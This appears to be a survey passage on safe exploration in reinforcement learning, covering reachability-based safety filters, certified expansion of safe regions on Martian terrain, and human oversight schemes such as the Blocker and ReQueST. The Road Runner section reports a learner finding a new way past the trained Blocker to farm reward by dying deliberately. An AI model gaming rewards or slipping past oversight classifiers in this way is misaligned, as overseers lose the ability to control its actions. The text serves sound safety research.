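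Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn V by trial instead. They added a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min[g(s), max over a of V(s′)].

The added term rules out the trivial solutions, since a constant can no longer satisfy the equation unless the margin is the same everywhere. Each update also shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge. With this change, Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

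In practice, a network can learn the trivial solution of rejecting every state. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, trained a network without a discount factor to predict whether a simulated one-legged hopping robot would fall. Its only fixed labels came from falls. The network rejected every state, including the 23.6 percent of test states that were safe.

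Discounting can also make an irrecoverable state appear safe, as the turbine example shows. If the margin is the reward plus 1, the state with a fuel level of 0.9 and humming of 0.75 has an exact value of −0.10, so it is irrecoverable. At γ = 0.99, however, its discounted value is about +0.09, which puts it on the safe side of the boundary, because the larger positive margins of the first few steps outweigh the small violation at the end. At γ = 0.999 the value is negative again. Training therefore usually starts with a lower γ and raises it towards 1.

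### A safety filter from ordinary Q-learning

Sue and colleagues keep the usual discounted sum and design a reward whose total changes sign at the boundary. The reward for each step outside the unsafe region is between 0 and 1, and is higher for states farther from the region. Entering the region at time step t brings a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)).

The crash penalty grows over time at the same rate that discounting shrinks it, whereas a fixed penalty would count for less the later the crash came. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is worth exactly −100 at the start of the run, whenever the crash comes. The discounted rewards before the crash always add up to less than 100, so the total is negative for every irrecoverable starting state. If the crash comes after 50 steps, the total is at most about −60. The total is positive for a state from which the system can stay safe.

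When the learned value of the task policy's action does not exceed a threshold, the filter replaces it with the highest-valued action. Sue and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where a car's shortest path to its goal ran through a forbidden circle. After a search over settings, they set the threshold at 67.38 instead of the ideal zero. Across ten training runs, no test episode had a violation, and the average return was 7.08. Two other methods also avoided all violations, but their average returns were only 2.84 and −2.10. Without any constraint, the average return was 46.38, but only 1.7 percent of episodes were safe. The filter also worked on policies it had not been trained with, and prevented violations even when actions were random. The one exception was a policy trained with the algorithm PPO, which stayed safe in 98.8 percent of episodes.

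A second test used a soft silicone limb, bent by heated wires, that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. Sue and colleagues trained the filter in a simulator built from data on the limb's random movements. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half the permitted tilt. The real limb stayed within bounds only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

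Unlike Hans and colleagues' turbine learner, this method needs unsafe experience. The large penalty appears in the data only when the system enters the unsafe region, and another training term uses states inside that region. The reward also requires the distance to the region, so the designer must know where it is. Training in simulation avoids real-world damage, provided that the simulator reproduces the danger.

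### Faster warnings, and dangers seen through a camera

Learned reachability values have the same weakness as the risk estimates described earlier, in that each update carries information about a failure back only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on a humanoid robot. Their value function predicts whether the robot will fall or be hit under its existing policy, so a "doomed" state here is one from which that policy fails to prevent either outcome. They compared Fisac and colleagues' one-step update with one that takes the worst margin over a stretch of random length, averaging 100 steps before they cut it to fit the recorded run.

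| Test | Doomed states accepted, one-step | Doomed states accepted, multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% |

The one-step method missed about half or more of the states from which harm could no longer be avoided in nearly every test. The multi-step method did far better, but on the real robot it still classified between a fifth and a third of these states as safe. A network trained directly on the outcomes of complete runs did slightly better in all five tests, though such outcomes are often unavailable while a robot is still operating. All the methods learned from failures that Chen and colleagues provoked by pushing the simulated robot towards unsafe states at the start of each run.

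Other recent work removes the need to write down a safety margin. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A spill is easy to see but hard to express as a formula. They trained a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a compact state and predicts how actions change it. A classifier trained on labelled images identifies failures, and the reachability calculation runs entirely on the world model's predictions.

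In a simulated test, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the learned value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier flagged the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The filter cut the share of attempts that toppled a block from 36 to 20 percent. The calculation causes no new accidents, but the world model's training data must still include some accidents. For the bag of sweets, the data included 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill.

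Gaps in the world model cause errors in the boundary. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model for a simulated car on data without any right turns, the filter needlessly rejected states from which only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports a more dangerous error. The training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area, and the model predicted that a car driving in would end up back in a safe spot.

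To address this, they train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the networks disagree beyond what ordinary noise would explain. If the disagreement exceeds a limit set from held-out familiar data, the reachability calculation treats the transition as hazardous. In one test with 1,000 safe training runs that never entered the forbidden area, the resulting boundary correctly rejected 95 percent of the unsafe states and accepted 93 percent of the safe ones. With a looser limit, it rejected 43 percent of the unsafe states.

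In that test, the region without data was also the dangerous region, which is the most favourable case for the method. Examples of real failures still helped considerably on a harder task, in which an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack. In this task, 41 percent of attempts failed without a filter and 30 percent failed with a filter that ignored uncertainty. A filter trained only on successful attempts reduced failures to 28 percent. The full method, which used both uncertainty and known failures, reduced them to 20 percent, but the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 percent.

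Two papers from late 2026 address errors that make states look safe when harm can no longer be avoided. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the world model's predictions with what the robot observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that a learned value is as likely to be too high as too low, so it can miss a danger without warning when obstacles are arranged in a rare way. They search for counterexamples during training and expand the accepted set from a conservative estimate, so the remaining errors should mostly be safe states that are wrongly excluded.

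### How much caution costs

Worst-case reachability is as strict about tiny risks as Hans and colleagues' definitions. Fontanari and colleagues give an example in which random disturbances are usually small but can occasionally overpower the controller. Under a worst-case analysis, the system can't safely reach its target from any state outside it, although from many states it would nearly always succeed. They instead learn the probability of reaching the target before a failure, which is 1 at the target and 0 at a failure. The target supplies the positive examples that their failures-only network lacked.

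They used this estimate to decide when the hopping robot should switch to a more careful policy. At the noise level used in training, the success rate rose from 90.8 to 97.2 percent. This was still below the 99 percent they had asked for, probably because the faster policy led the robot into states that were rare in the training data.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best long-run performance a learner can achieve with a perfect safety filter equals that of the best safe policy. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. It therefore leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every unsafe one into a safe policy. A filter that also blocks safe actions loses this guarantee, because the best policy may need one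 of them.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. One relied on the learned value alone and allowed some violations during training, though fewer than two standard methods without a filter. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car reached a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. With this second filter, the car had no violations in any of five runs on either of two tasks, and earned at least as much reward as with the standard methods. But both filters were produced by reachability learning in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

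Lim and colleagues avoid that stage by collecting all their data with a safe policy. Their method assumes this policy is available, and they either write it by hand or build it from existing data. The learning target uses the same policy, and a further term keeps the final policy close to it. In practice, they still allow a small probability of entering unsafe states.

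## Expanding a known safe region step by step (from 2012)

A trusted policy keeps a learner out of danger but limits what the learner can find out. To improve on the policy, the learner has to try actions the policy would not take. In one line of work, the learner does this in small steps, each starting from states it already has reason to trust.

### Noise around a safe policy

García and Fernández start from a *baseline policy* that performs the task safely but not well. The learner stores cases, each made up of a state, the action it took there and an estimate of the reward that followed. A state is *known* if the nearest stored case is within a threshold distance, and every other state counts as risky. García and Fernández set the threshold to the average distance between successive states under the baseline policy, so a known state is within about one ordinary step of a stored case.

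In the first phase, the learner only copies the baseline policy. In a known state, it repeats the action of the nearest stored case. In an unknown state, the baseline policy acts and the learner stores the new case. After 40 to 50 trials of a simulated parking task, the learner took nearly every step from memory. In a simulated helicopter task, a learner without this fallback stored every step of 100 flights, or 600,000 cases, and still crashed continually because small copying errors led it into states unlike any it had stored.

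In the second phase, the learner adds random noise to its actions. If the noise carries it into an unknown state, the baseline policy takes over until the learner is back in a known one. To keep out poor and failed episodes, the learner expands the known region by adding new states to its memory only if the episode's total reward was within 5 percent of the best so far.

The amount of noise determines the risk. In the parking task, a car moving at constant speed must steer around an obstacle into a garage, and the baseline policy takes the long way round. With little or no noise, the car had no collisions in 500 trials but hardly improved on the baseline. The noise level that earned the most reward, about 6.1 per trial against the baseline's 4.75, caused 78.8 collisions on average, about one in every six trials.

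The helicopter, which had to hover near a fixed point in the wind, did much better. Its penalty grew with its distance from that point. At a medium noise level, it never crashed in 5,000 episodes, and its penalty averaged about 36,000 per episode, compared with 85,100 for the copied policy. More noise reduced the average to about 15,100 but caused some crashes.

The best place for the helicopter to hover is in the middle of the known region, far from the speeds and angles at which it crashes, whereas the car's best routes into the garage pass close to the obstacle. The distance threshold doesn't indicate which direction is dangerous, so exploration noise is as likely to push the car towards the obstacle as away from it. García and Fernández acknowledge that if the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the danger, the learner will often explore into the danger. The known region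 is also safe only under the conditions in which the learner built it. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering, the car collided repeatedly even without exploration noise.

### A safe state with no way back

A harmless state can still be a bad place to go if the learner cannot get back from it. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of a ski slope that leads into a valley with no lift. They point out that physical systems rarely meet the usual assumption that a learner can get from every state to every other.

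Their alternative is to require a way home. Suppose that someone recalls the learner at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

average over possible worlds of P(the learner gets from S_T back to its home state) ≥ δ.

The average is over the learner's beliefs about how its surroundings behave. At δ = 0.98, the learner must have at least a 98 percent chance of getting home whenever the recall comes.

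Moldovan and Abbeel use small counterexamples to show why simpler safety conditions fail. A list of forbidden states and actions is not enough, because the risk depends on how often the learner takes an action. An action with a 10 percent chance of ending in a trap may be acceptable once, but a learner that takes it 22 times has less than a 10 percent chance of avoiding the trap. It is also not enough for every possible world to have some way home, because the learner may not know which one to take. The learner needs a single return policy that works across the worlds it considers possible.

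Planning with an average of the possible worlds is also unsafe. For example, suppose a door is equally likely to be permanently locked or always open. The average of the two is a door that opens on half of all attempts, so a learner that plans with the average predicts that it will get out after a few tries, even though it can never get out if the door is locked.

Deciding whether a policy that meets the condition exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to check. They first compute the best return policy, then look for the most informative exploration policy that keeps a lower bound on the chance of return above δ. The bound can underestimate this chance. In one grid world, where the learner could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, one move had an 80 percent chance of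 leaving a way back. The method put that chance at only 60 percent, so it allowed the move only for δ up to 0.6.

They also simulated a rover on a real height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater that it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the fall in entropy.

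| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped the rover learn here, although the rover that learned the most was allowed a 30 percent risk of never getting home. When the required probability of getting home was 1.0, safe exploration was impossible.

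The return condition also excludes irrecoverable states. For the braking car, home is any standstill clear of the obstacle. At 80 km/h, the car cannot reach home from 20 m from the obstacle, but it can from 35 m if it brakes at once. The condition therefore permits the near-danger state at 35 m but not the action of holding speed there. It also rules out harmless one-way moves, such as a robot going through a door that locks behind it into a safe room.

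### Certifying a state before the first visit

A return path is useful only if the states along it are safe, and the learner has to establish this without trying them. One way is to assume that safety changes gradually. Suppose that a rover measures a safety score that is 0.8 above its limit, and that the score changes by at most 2 per metre. The score cannot fall below the limit within 0.8/2 = 0.4 m, so every state within 0.4 m is safe, and the rover has not had to visit any of them. The maximum rate of change is the *Lipschitz constant*, L. In general, a measurement at state s certifies another state s′ if

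score(s) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ limit.

The rover can now drive to the edge of the certified area and measure again. If the score really falls by 1 per metre in that direction, the true boundary is 0.8 m from the start. At 0.4 m the score is 0.4 above the limit, which certifies another 0.2 m, and the next measurement certifies 0.1 m more. Each step halves the remaining distance, so the rover approaches the boundary without crossing it. If it knows the score only to within 0.05 and subtracts that amount to be safe, it stops just short of 0.75 m and needlessly excludes the last 5 cm.

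Noisy measurements require a statistical version. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause model the score with a *Gaussian process*, which gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for every state, including unvisited ones. The standard deviation is small near a measurement and grows with distance, at a rate that depends on a *length scale* expressing how smooth the user expects the score to be.

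The learner uses only the lower end of the confidence interval for a state's score to decide whether the state is safe. Suppose the interval extends two standard deviations either side of the prediction. If a state's predicted score is 0.8 above the limit with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower end is 0.2 below the limit and the learner stays out. If a measurement nearby leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, the lower end rises to 0.2 above the limit and the state becomes acceptable.

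Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to its region if it meets three conditions:

- It is *safe*, meaning that the lower bound on its score is above the limit.
- It is *reachable* in one step from the current region.
- It is *returnable*, meaning that a path through safe states leads from it back to the region.

A flat spot on the far side of a ravine is safe but not reachable. The flat floor of a steep crater may be safe and reachable but not returnable.

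In each round, the algorithm looks within the region for states whose measurement, if high enough, could certify new states as safe. It picks the one whose score is most uncertain, sends the learner there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the region. It stops when it knows the scores of all these states to within a chosen tolerance. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner never enters a state below the limit and finds the whole region it could safely reach, up to that tolerance, after a finite number of measurements. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a known, deterministic rule for moving between them.

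### Tests on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 to be cautious. One corner of the area had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each strategy ran for 525 rounds or until the rover attempted something unsafe.

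SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With the return condition but no safety limit, it treated every square as accessible, drove over the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. A version with both constraints that measured the most uncertain safe place stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe action.

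These runs did not use the full theoretical guarantee. In the proof, each confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard deviation either side of the prediction, and this multiple grows over time to keep the probability of any error during the whole run low. That would have made the rover very cautious, so Turchetta and colleagues kept the multiple constant, which aims to keep each round safe. They also classified states directly from these intervals, without the Lipschitz constant.

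SafeMDP maps the whole safe region, even if the rover only needs to reach one place. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presented a goal-directed version called GoOSE. It keeps a second, optimistic region of states that could still be safe, judging by the upper ends of the confidence intervals. The algorithm plans a route to the goal through this optimistic region and takes measurements only where they could certify the next uncertain states along the way. If the measurements rule out the goal, the algorithm requests another.

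On 64 route-finding problems from 16 sites on Mars, GoOSE needed 30.0 percent as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path. It had 12.7 percent of SafeMDP's exploration cost and 37.8 percent of its computing time per round. SEO, a competing method, had only 0.7 percent of SafeMDP's exploration cost, but it took five times as long as SafeMDP to compute and could not guarantee finding a path where one existed. GoOSE keeps SafeMDP's worst-case guarantee, so its gains come from not measuring irrelevant parts of the boundary.

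### Learning the dynamics along the way

Unlike a rover on a grid, many learners don't know where each move will take them. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, apply the smoothness assumption to the dynamics instead of to a safety score. Taking the same action from two similar states should lead to two similar states. Suppose an action took a robot from state A to state B, and differences between starting states grow by a factor of at most 1.5. From a state 0.2 m from A, the same action must then lead to within 0.3 m of B. If the robot knows a way home from every state in that circle, the new starting state is safe too. Each further observation adds another circle, and the true outcome must lie where all of them overlap.

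This guarantee is certain, not just highly probable, as long as the assumed factor is not too low. It also needs no safety score, because Bıyık and colleagues define a safe state as one from which the robot can return to its starting set. This definition excludes crashes that leave the robot unable to move, but not collisions after which it could still return.

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, replace the explicit list of safe states with a learned barrier function, one whose accepted region the policy never leaves. Their learner starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost nothing, and has no earlier data and no dynamics model. It then repeats a cycle:

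1. It collects data while staying inside the region that the current barrier function accepts.
2. It fits a dynamics model to all the data so far.
3. It trains the barrier function on the model's predictions, by searching for accepted states from which the policy would leave the accepted region and correcting the function there. A further term in the training favours a larger region.
4. It improves the policy within the new region.

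Luo and Ma tested this on simple simulated tasks with two to four state variables, some of which required the learner to go close to the safety limit to earn a high reward. Earlier methods needed hundreds of violations to achieve decent rewards, while Luo and Ma's method had none. The guarantee holds only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its error estimates are large enough to cover the true next state. Calibration matters most just beyond the edge of the data, where it depends on how well a neural network extrapolates.

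Another way to enlarge the region is to improve the backup policy. A *backup barrier function* accepts a state if a backup policy could keep the system safe from there, so a poor backup policy produces a small region. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, combine several backup policies and use reinforcement learning to train another that can recover from states the others cannot. Their method, RLBUS, had no violations during training on an inverted pendulum and explored a larger area than the original backup policies allowed. The pendulum is a standard first test for a controller and has few state variables, so the result does not show how well the method would work with many.

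### How far the region can grow

In all of these methods, a better model allows a larger region, which provides data for a better model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask where this process ends. They represent the learner's knowledge as an *uncertain model*, which lists every next state that could follow each action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs that break no constraint and whose possible next states all have an action in the same zone, so the learner can act inside it indefinitely without harm.

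Their algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it finds the largest feasible zone under the current model. In the second, the learner explores that zone, and the algorithm removes from the model any outcomes that observations have ruled out or that no sufficiently smooth dynamics could produce given everything else in the model. With fewer possible outcomes, actions qualify more easily, so the zone can only grow. The process ends at an *equilibrium*, where the zone is the largest that the model allows and the model is the most precise that the zone's data allow.

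Yang, Zheng and Li also prove that some link between the inside and outside of the zone is necessary. Once the zone is the largest possible under the current model, it can grow only if the algorithm rules out an outcome of some action outside it. Since all the data come from inside, the algorithm needs an assumption, such as smoothness, to learn about actions outside. This result makes precise the earlier argument about two worlds that differ only at an unvisited state.

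The equilibrium can be smaller than the truly safe region, because safe experiments cannot always remove all the uncertainty. The learner may also be unable to reach a second safe area on the far side of a hazard unless someone restarts it there. Finding the most precise model exactly is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm removes only outcomes that meet a simpler test. On classic control tasks, it reached an equilibrium within a few rounds, with no violations. The setting makes learning easier, however, because the dynamics are deterministic and the learner can start an experiment from any state it chooses.

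### When the same action can have different outcomes

A rover on sand may aim for one square and slide into the next. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to such random dynamics, which affect both the rover's trip out and its return.

On the way out, every square the rover might reach must be certified, not just its target. If the rover aims north but has a 5 percent chance of sliding east, the eastern square must also be safe and have a way back. Shinde and colleagues call this *safe arrival*. On the way back, a fixed route would fail at the first slip, so they instead require that in every state along the way, some action has a chance of bringing the rover closer to the trusted region and no chance of taking it outside the set of acceptable states. The rover may slip and replan many times, but it will eventually get back with probability 1, though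 there is no limit on how long this may take.

Under these conditions, a one-in-a-million slide counts the same as a common one, so the rover may not be allowed to explore at all on very slippery ground. The rover must also know the probability of each slide in advance, even though it does not know which squares are dangerous. For continuous states, keeping track of all the sets takes too much computation, so Shinde and colleagues drop the return condition. The robot still tries to avoid unsafe states, but it can get stuck. They also apply the approach to robots that must push unfamiliar objects, such as items in a pantry, and demonstrate it on a real robot arm.

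### What the certificates take for granted

All of these methods need a safe start. García and Fernández tested what happens without one by giving the helicopter learner a poor initial memory. With a memory that caused occasional crashes, the learner crashed more often during training but still learned to hover well. With one that caused a crash in nearly every episode, it crashed even more and settled on a worse policy. Initial errors are a bigger problem for methods that certify new states from old ones, because one false certificate can lead to others.

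The smoothness assumption is harder to check. In the example of the rover with a score 0.8 above the limit, suppose the true maximum rate of change is 4 per metre, not the assumed 2. The measurement still certifies 0.4 m, but at that distance the score could be 0.8 below the limit. Overestimating the rate is safe but slows exploration. At an assumed rate of 8 per metre, the same measurement certifies only 0.1 m, and a rover that moves in one-metre steps can't go anywhere.

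Turchetta and colleagues say that the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate, so they relied on confidence intervals in their experiments. But the intervals depend on the length scale, which someone also has to choose. For SafeMDP, they had to tune such settings to get both safety and useful exploration. For GoOSE, they fitted them to 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations on each map, including places the rover might not have been able to visit safely. They suggest that satellite images could supply such data on Mars, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no equivalent source.

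Most of the methods also need a score that the learner can measure while it is still safe, such as height, slope or the distance to a visible obstacle. A contact sensor does not provide one, because it gives the same reading everywhere until the collision. Smoothness does not help with such a signal because it jumps at the boundary.

Even a measurable score fails if the hazard begins abruptly. A rover on a flat plateau, three metres from a cliff edge, might have a slope limit of 25 degrees, or 0.47 m of height per metre, and assume that steepness changes by at most 0.1 per metre. Because the ground beneath it is level, it would classify everything within 4.7 m as safe, including the drop. Its measurements on the way to the edge would all be correct, but none would show that the assumption was wrong.

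The Gaussian process has the same problem. With the length scale of 14.5 m and the other settings from the SafeMDP test, the height difference between neighbouring squares has a standard deviation of about 0.9 m before the rover has measured anything. A ten-metre drop from one square to the next is about eleven standard deviations, so the model gives cliffs almost no probability. A shorter length scale would allow for them, but the rover would learn less about the surrounding squares from each measurement, and its safe region would grow more slowly everywhere.

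A sensor that works at a distance can solve the problem for some hazards. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover could measure the height of a point 20 m away with a typical error of about 2 cm, so it could detect a cliff in its line of sight well before reaching it. But a thin crust over a hole has the same height and slope as solid ground, so this rover could not detect it even with careful measurements from nearby.

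## Asking people about blocked actions and imagined states (from 2017)

A rover's sensors may not distinguish a thin crust over a hole from solid ground, but a person who knows the terrain might. People can often recognise a danger before it causes harm, even when nobody has defined a score to measure it. A learner can use this knowledge by letting a person block its dangerous actions, or by asking a person to judge situations it has only imagined.

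### Blocking actions before they take effect

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) places a person between the learner and its environment, where they see the current state and the action the learner proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of the reward. Each state and proposed action is recorded, along with whether the person blocked the action. A classifier called the *Blocker* learns to predict these decisions from the recorded data. Once it does well on held-out examples, it permanently replaces the person.

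Each example of danger in this data set pairs a near-danger state with the action that would have led to harm. A person supplies the label, which would otherwise have come from a crash. This works best if a single action can still prevent the catastrophe just before it happens, and Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes of this kind. Losing a point in the video game Pong is different, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would have to understand the game well to spot it.

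Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games, with a person watching for the first four and a half hours. The catastrophes to prevent were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other learners, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden area near the bottom of the screen.

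The Blocker has to stay in place after training. A comparison learner received the penalties, but its actions were not blocked after the first phase, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, a learner that had mastered the game still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred episodes. The attempts stopped only when Saunders and colleagues turned off learning and made the learner always choose its most probable action. This suggests the same forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had found in deep Q-networks.

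The Blocker partly failed in Road Runner. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others, which presumably misled the Blocker, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but that is still one death every 10,000 frames. A missed danger is especially harmful when it brings reward, because a learner that maximises reward will eventually find it and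 return to it.

The time a person spends labelling is the time per label, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. There were only 166 observations per catastrophe because a new learner attempts catastrophes often. Once the learner had learned to avoid them, the number rose to about 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from.

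Later methods make more use of each intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward, so the person's correction no longer has to be nearly optimal. Another stores corrections alongside demonstrations for later training. Both still need someone to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* hands these decisions to a second agent, which learns alongside the first when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person remains ready to take over if it fails.

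### Asking about situations that never happened

Saunders and colleagues suggested that a learner with a good model of the world might know that an action is catastrophic without trying it, just as chemists avoid certain substances to which nobody has ever been exposed. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues developed a method of this kind, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It works as follows:

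1. The system collects records of movement through the environment. From these it learns a generative model, which produces plausible starting states, and a dynamics model. The records can come from random actions, as in the experiments, or from safe demonstrations.
2. It uses the two models to compose imaginary sequences of states and actions.
3. A person labels each step of a sequence as good, unsafe or neutral.
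4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The *reward model* averages their predictions and assigns a fixed reward to each label, such as 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied. An agent then uses the dynamics model to plan the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The person only has to recognise hazardous states. The planner finds the states that lead to them by looking ahead, up to 500 steps in one experiment.

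The system composes each sequence τ by maximising J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here J measures how useful a label would be, p is the probability of the sequence under the learned models, and λ determines how much realism counts. There are four versions of J:

- *Uncertainty* selects sequences on which the networks disagree most.
- *High predicted reward* selects what the reward model considers best. If the person disagrees, the label corrects an error that an agent would otherwise have exploited, such as a missed danger.
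- *Low predicted reward* selects what the model considers most dangerous. The person either confirms this, which adds an unsafe example to a data set that usually has few, or corrects a needless exclusion.
- *Novelty* selects sequences far from those already labelled. This helps most at the start, when disagreement between the networks is still a poor guide.

Networks trained on the same labels tend to agree near labelled examples and disagree where the label changes, so the most uncertain queries tend to lie along the boundary. Suppose a hazard begins somewhere on a line one metre long, with one end known to be safe and the other unsafe. Querying the midpoint of the stretch that could contain the boundary halves that stretch, whatever the answer. Seven such queries reduce it to less than a centimetre, whereas it would take about 250 queries at random points to do as well on average.

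Uncertainty does not reveal an error that all the networks share. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the first demonstrations showed neutral states near the start and good ones at the goal, which was up and to the right. The reward model therefore predicted high rewards past the goal, toward the upper-right corner. The queries chosen for high predicted reward fell in that corner, and their labels corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

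In the trap-region task described at the start, the agent began training in the corner far from the trap and began testing in the opposite corner, close to it. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which were limited to questions about states their agents had reached, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75 percent of test runs.

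Hazardous states were easy to imagine in this task. Reddy and colleagues supplied the dynamics model, and a simulated user gave the labels. They also set λ to zero, so a query could jump from the start to any point on the map, including the trap. The trap was just a pair of coordinates, and the system did not have to learn what falling into it looks like. When testing started from the same place as training, ReQueST performed no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse.

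Realistic queries worked best in a harder test, an image-based car-racing game. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most, because the car seldom produced unsafe examples without them. But the dynamics model learned from random driving, which can take the car off the road. Reddy and colleagues argue that this risk is acceptable if the same model is then used for many tasks.

### Real people and a three-dimensional world

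*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random data and the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent sees a simulated arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 runs, or 10 million frames, from which a network learned to predict future images. One contractor then spent ten hours rating 700 imagined video clips by drawing a curve under each, high when the agent approached an apple and low when it came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the other 200 showed behavior the reward model scored highest or lowest.

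The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent acting at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but only after more than 900 falls during training. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20. The remaining events were all mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

Rahtz and colleagues also discarded every run in which a contractor had fallen, retrained the image model on the rest and collected new ratings. The final agent was about as safe as before, although the model's training data contained no falls. The rating instructions help to explain this, since they required the lowest rating as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, with no intermediate ratings. The model therefore only had to show the approach to the edge, and the ratings created a buffer zone in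 front of the drop.

In another version, the distance between two red blocks encoded the agent's reward. The ordinary learner pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and barely learned to collect apples. ReQueST was the only method that produced a capable agent, because the contractor could see that the agent should not touch the blocks.

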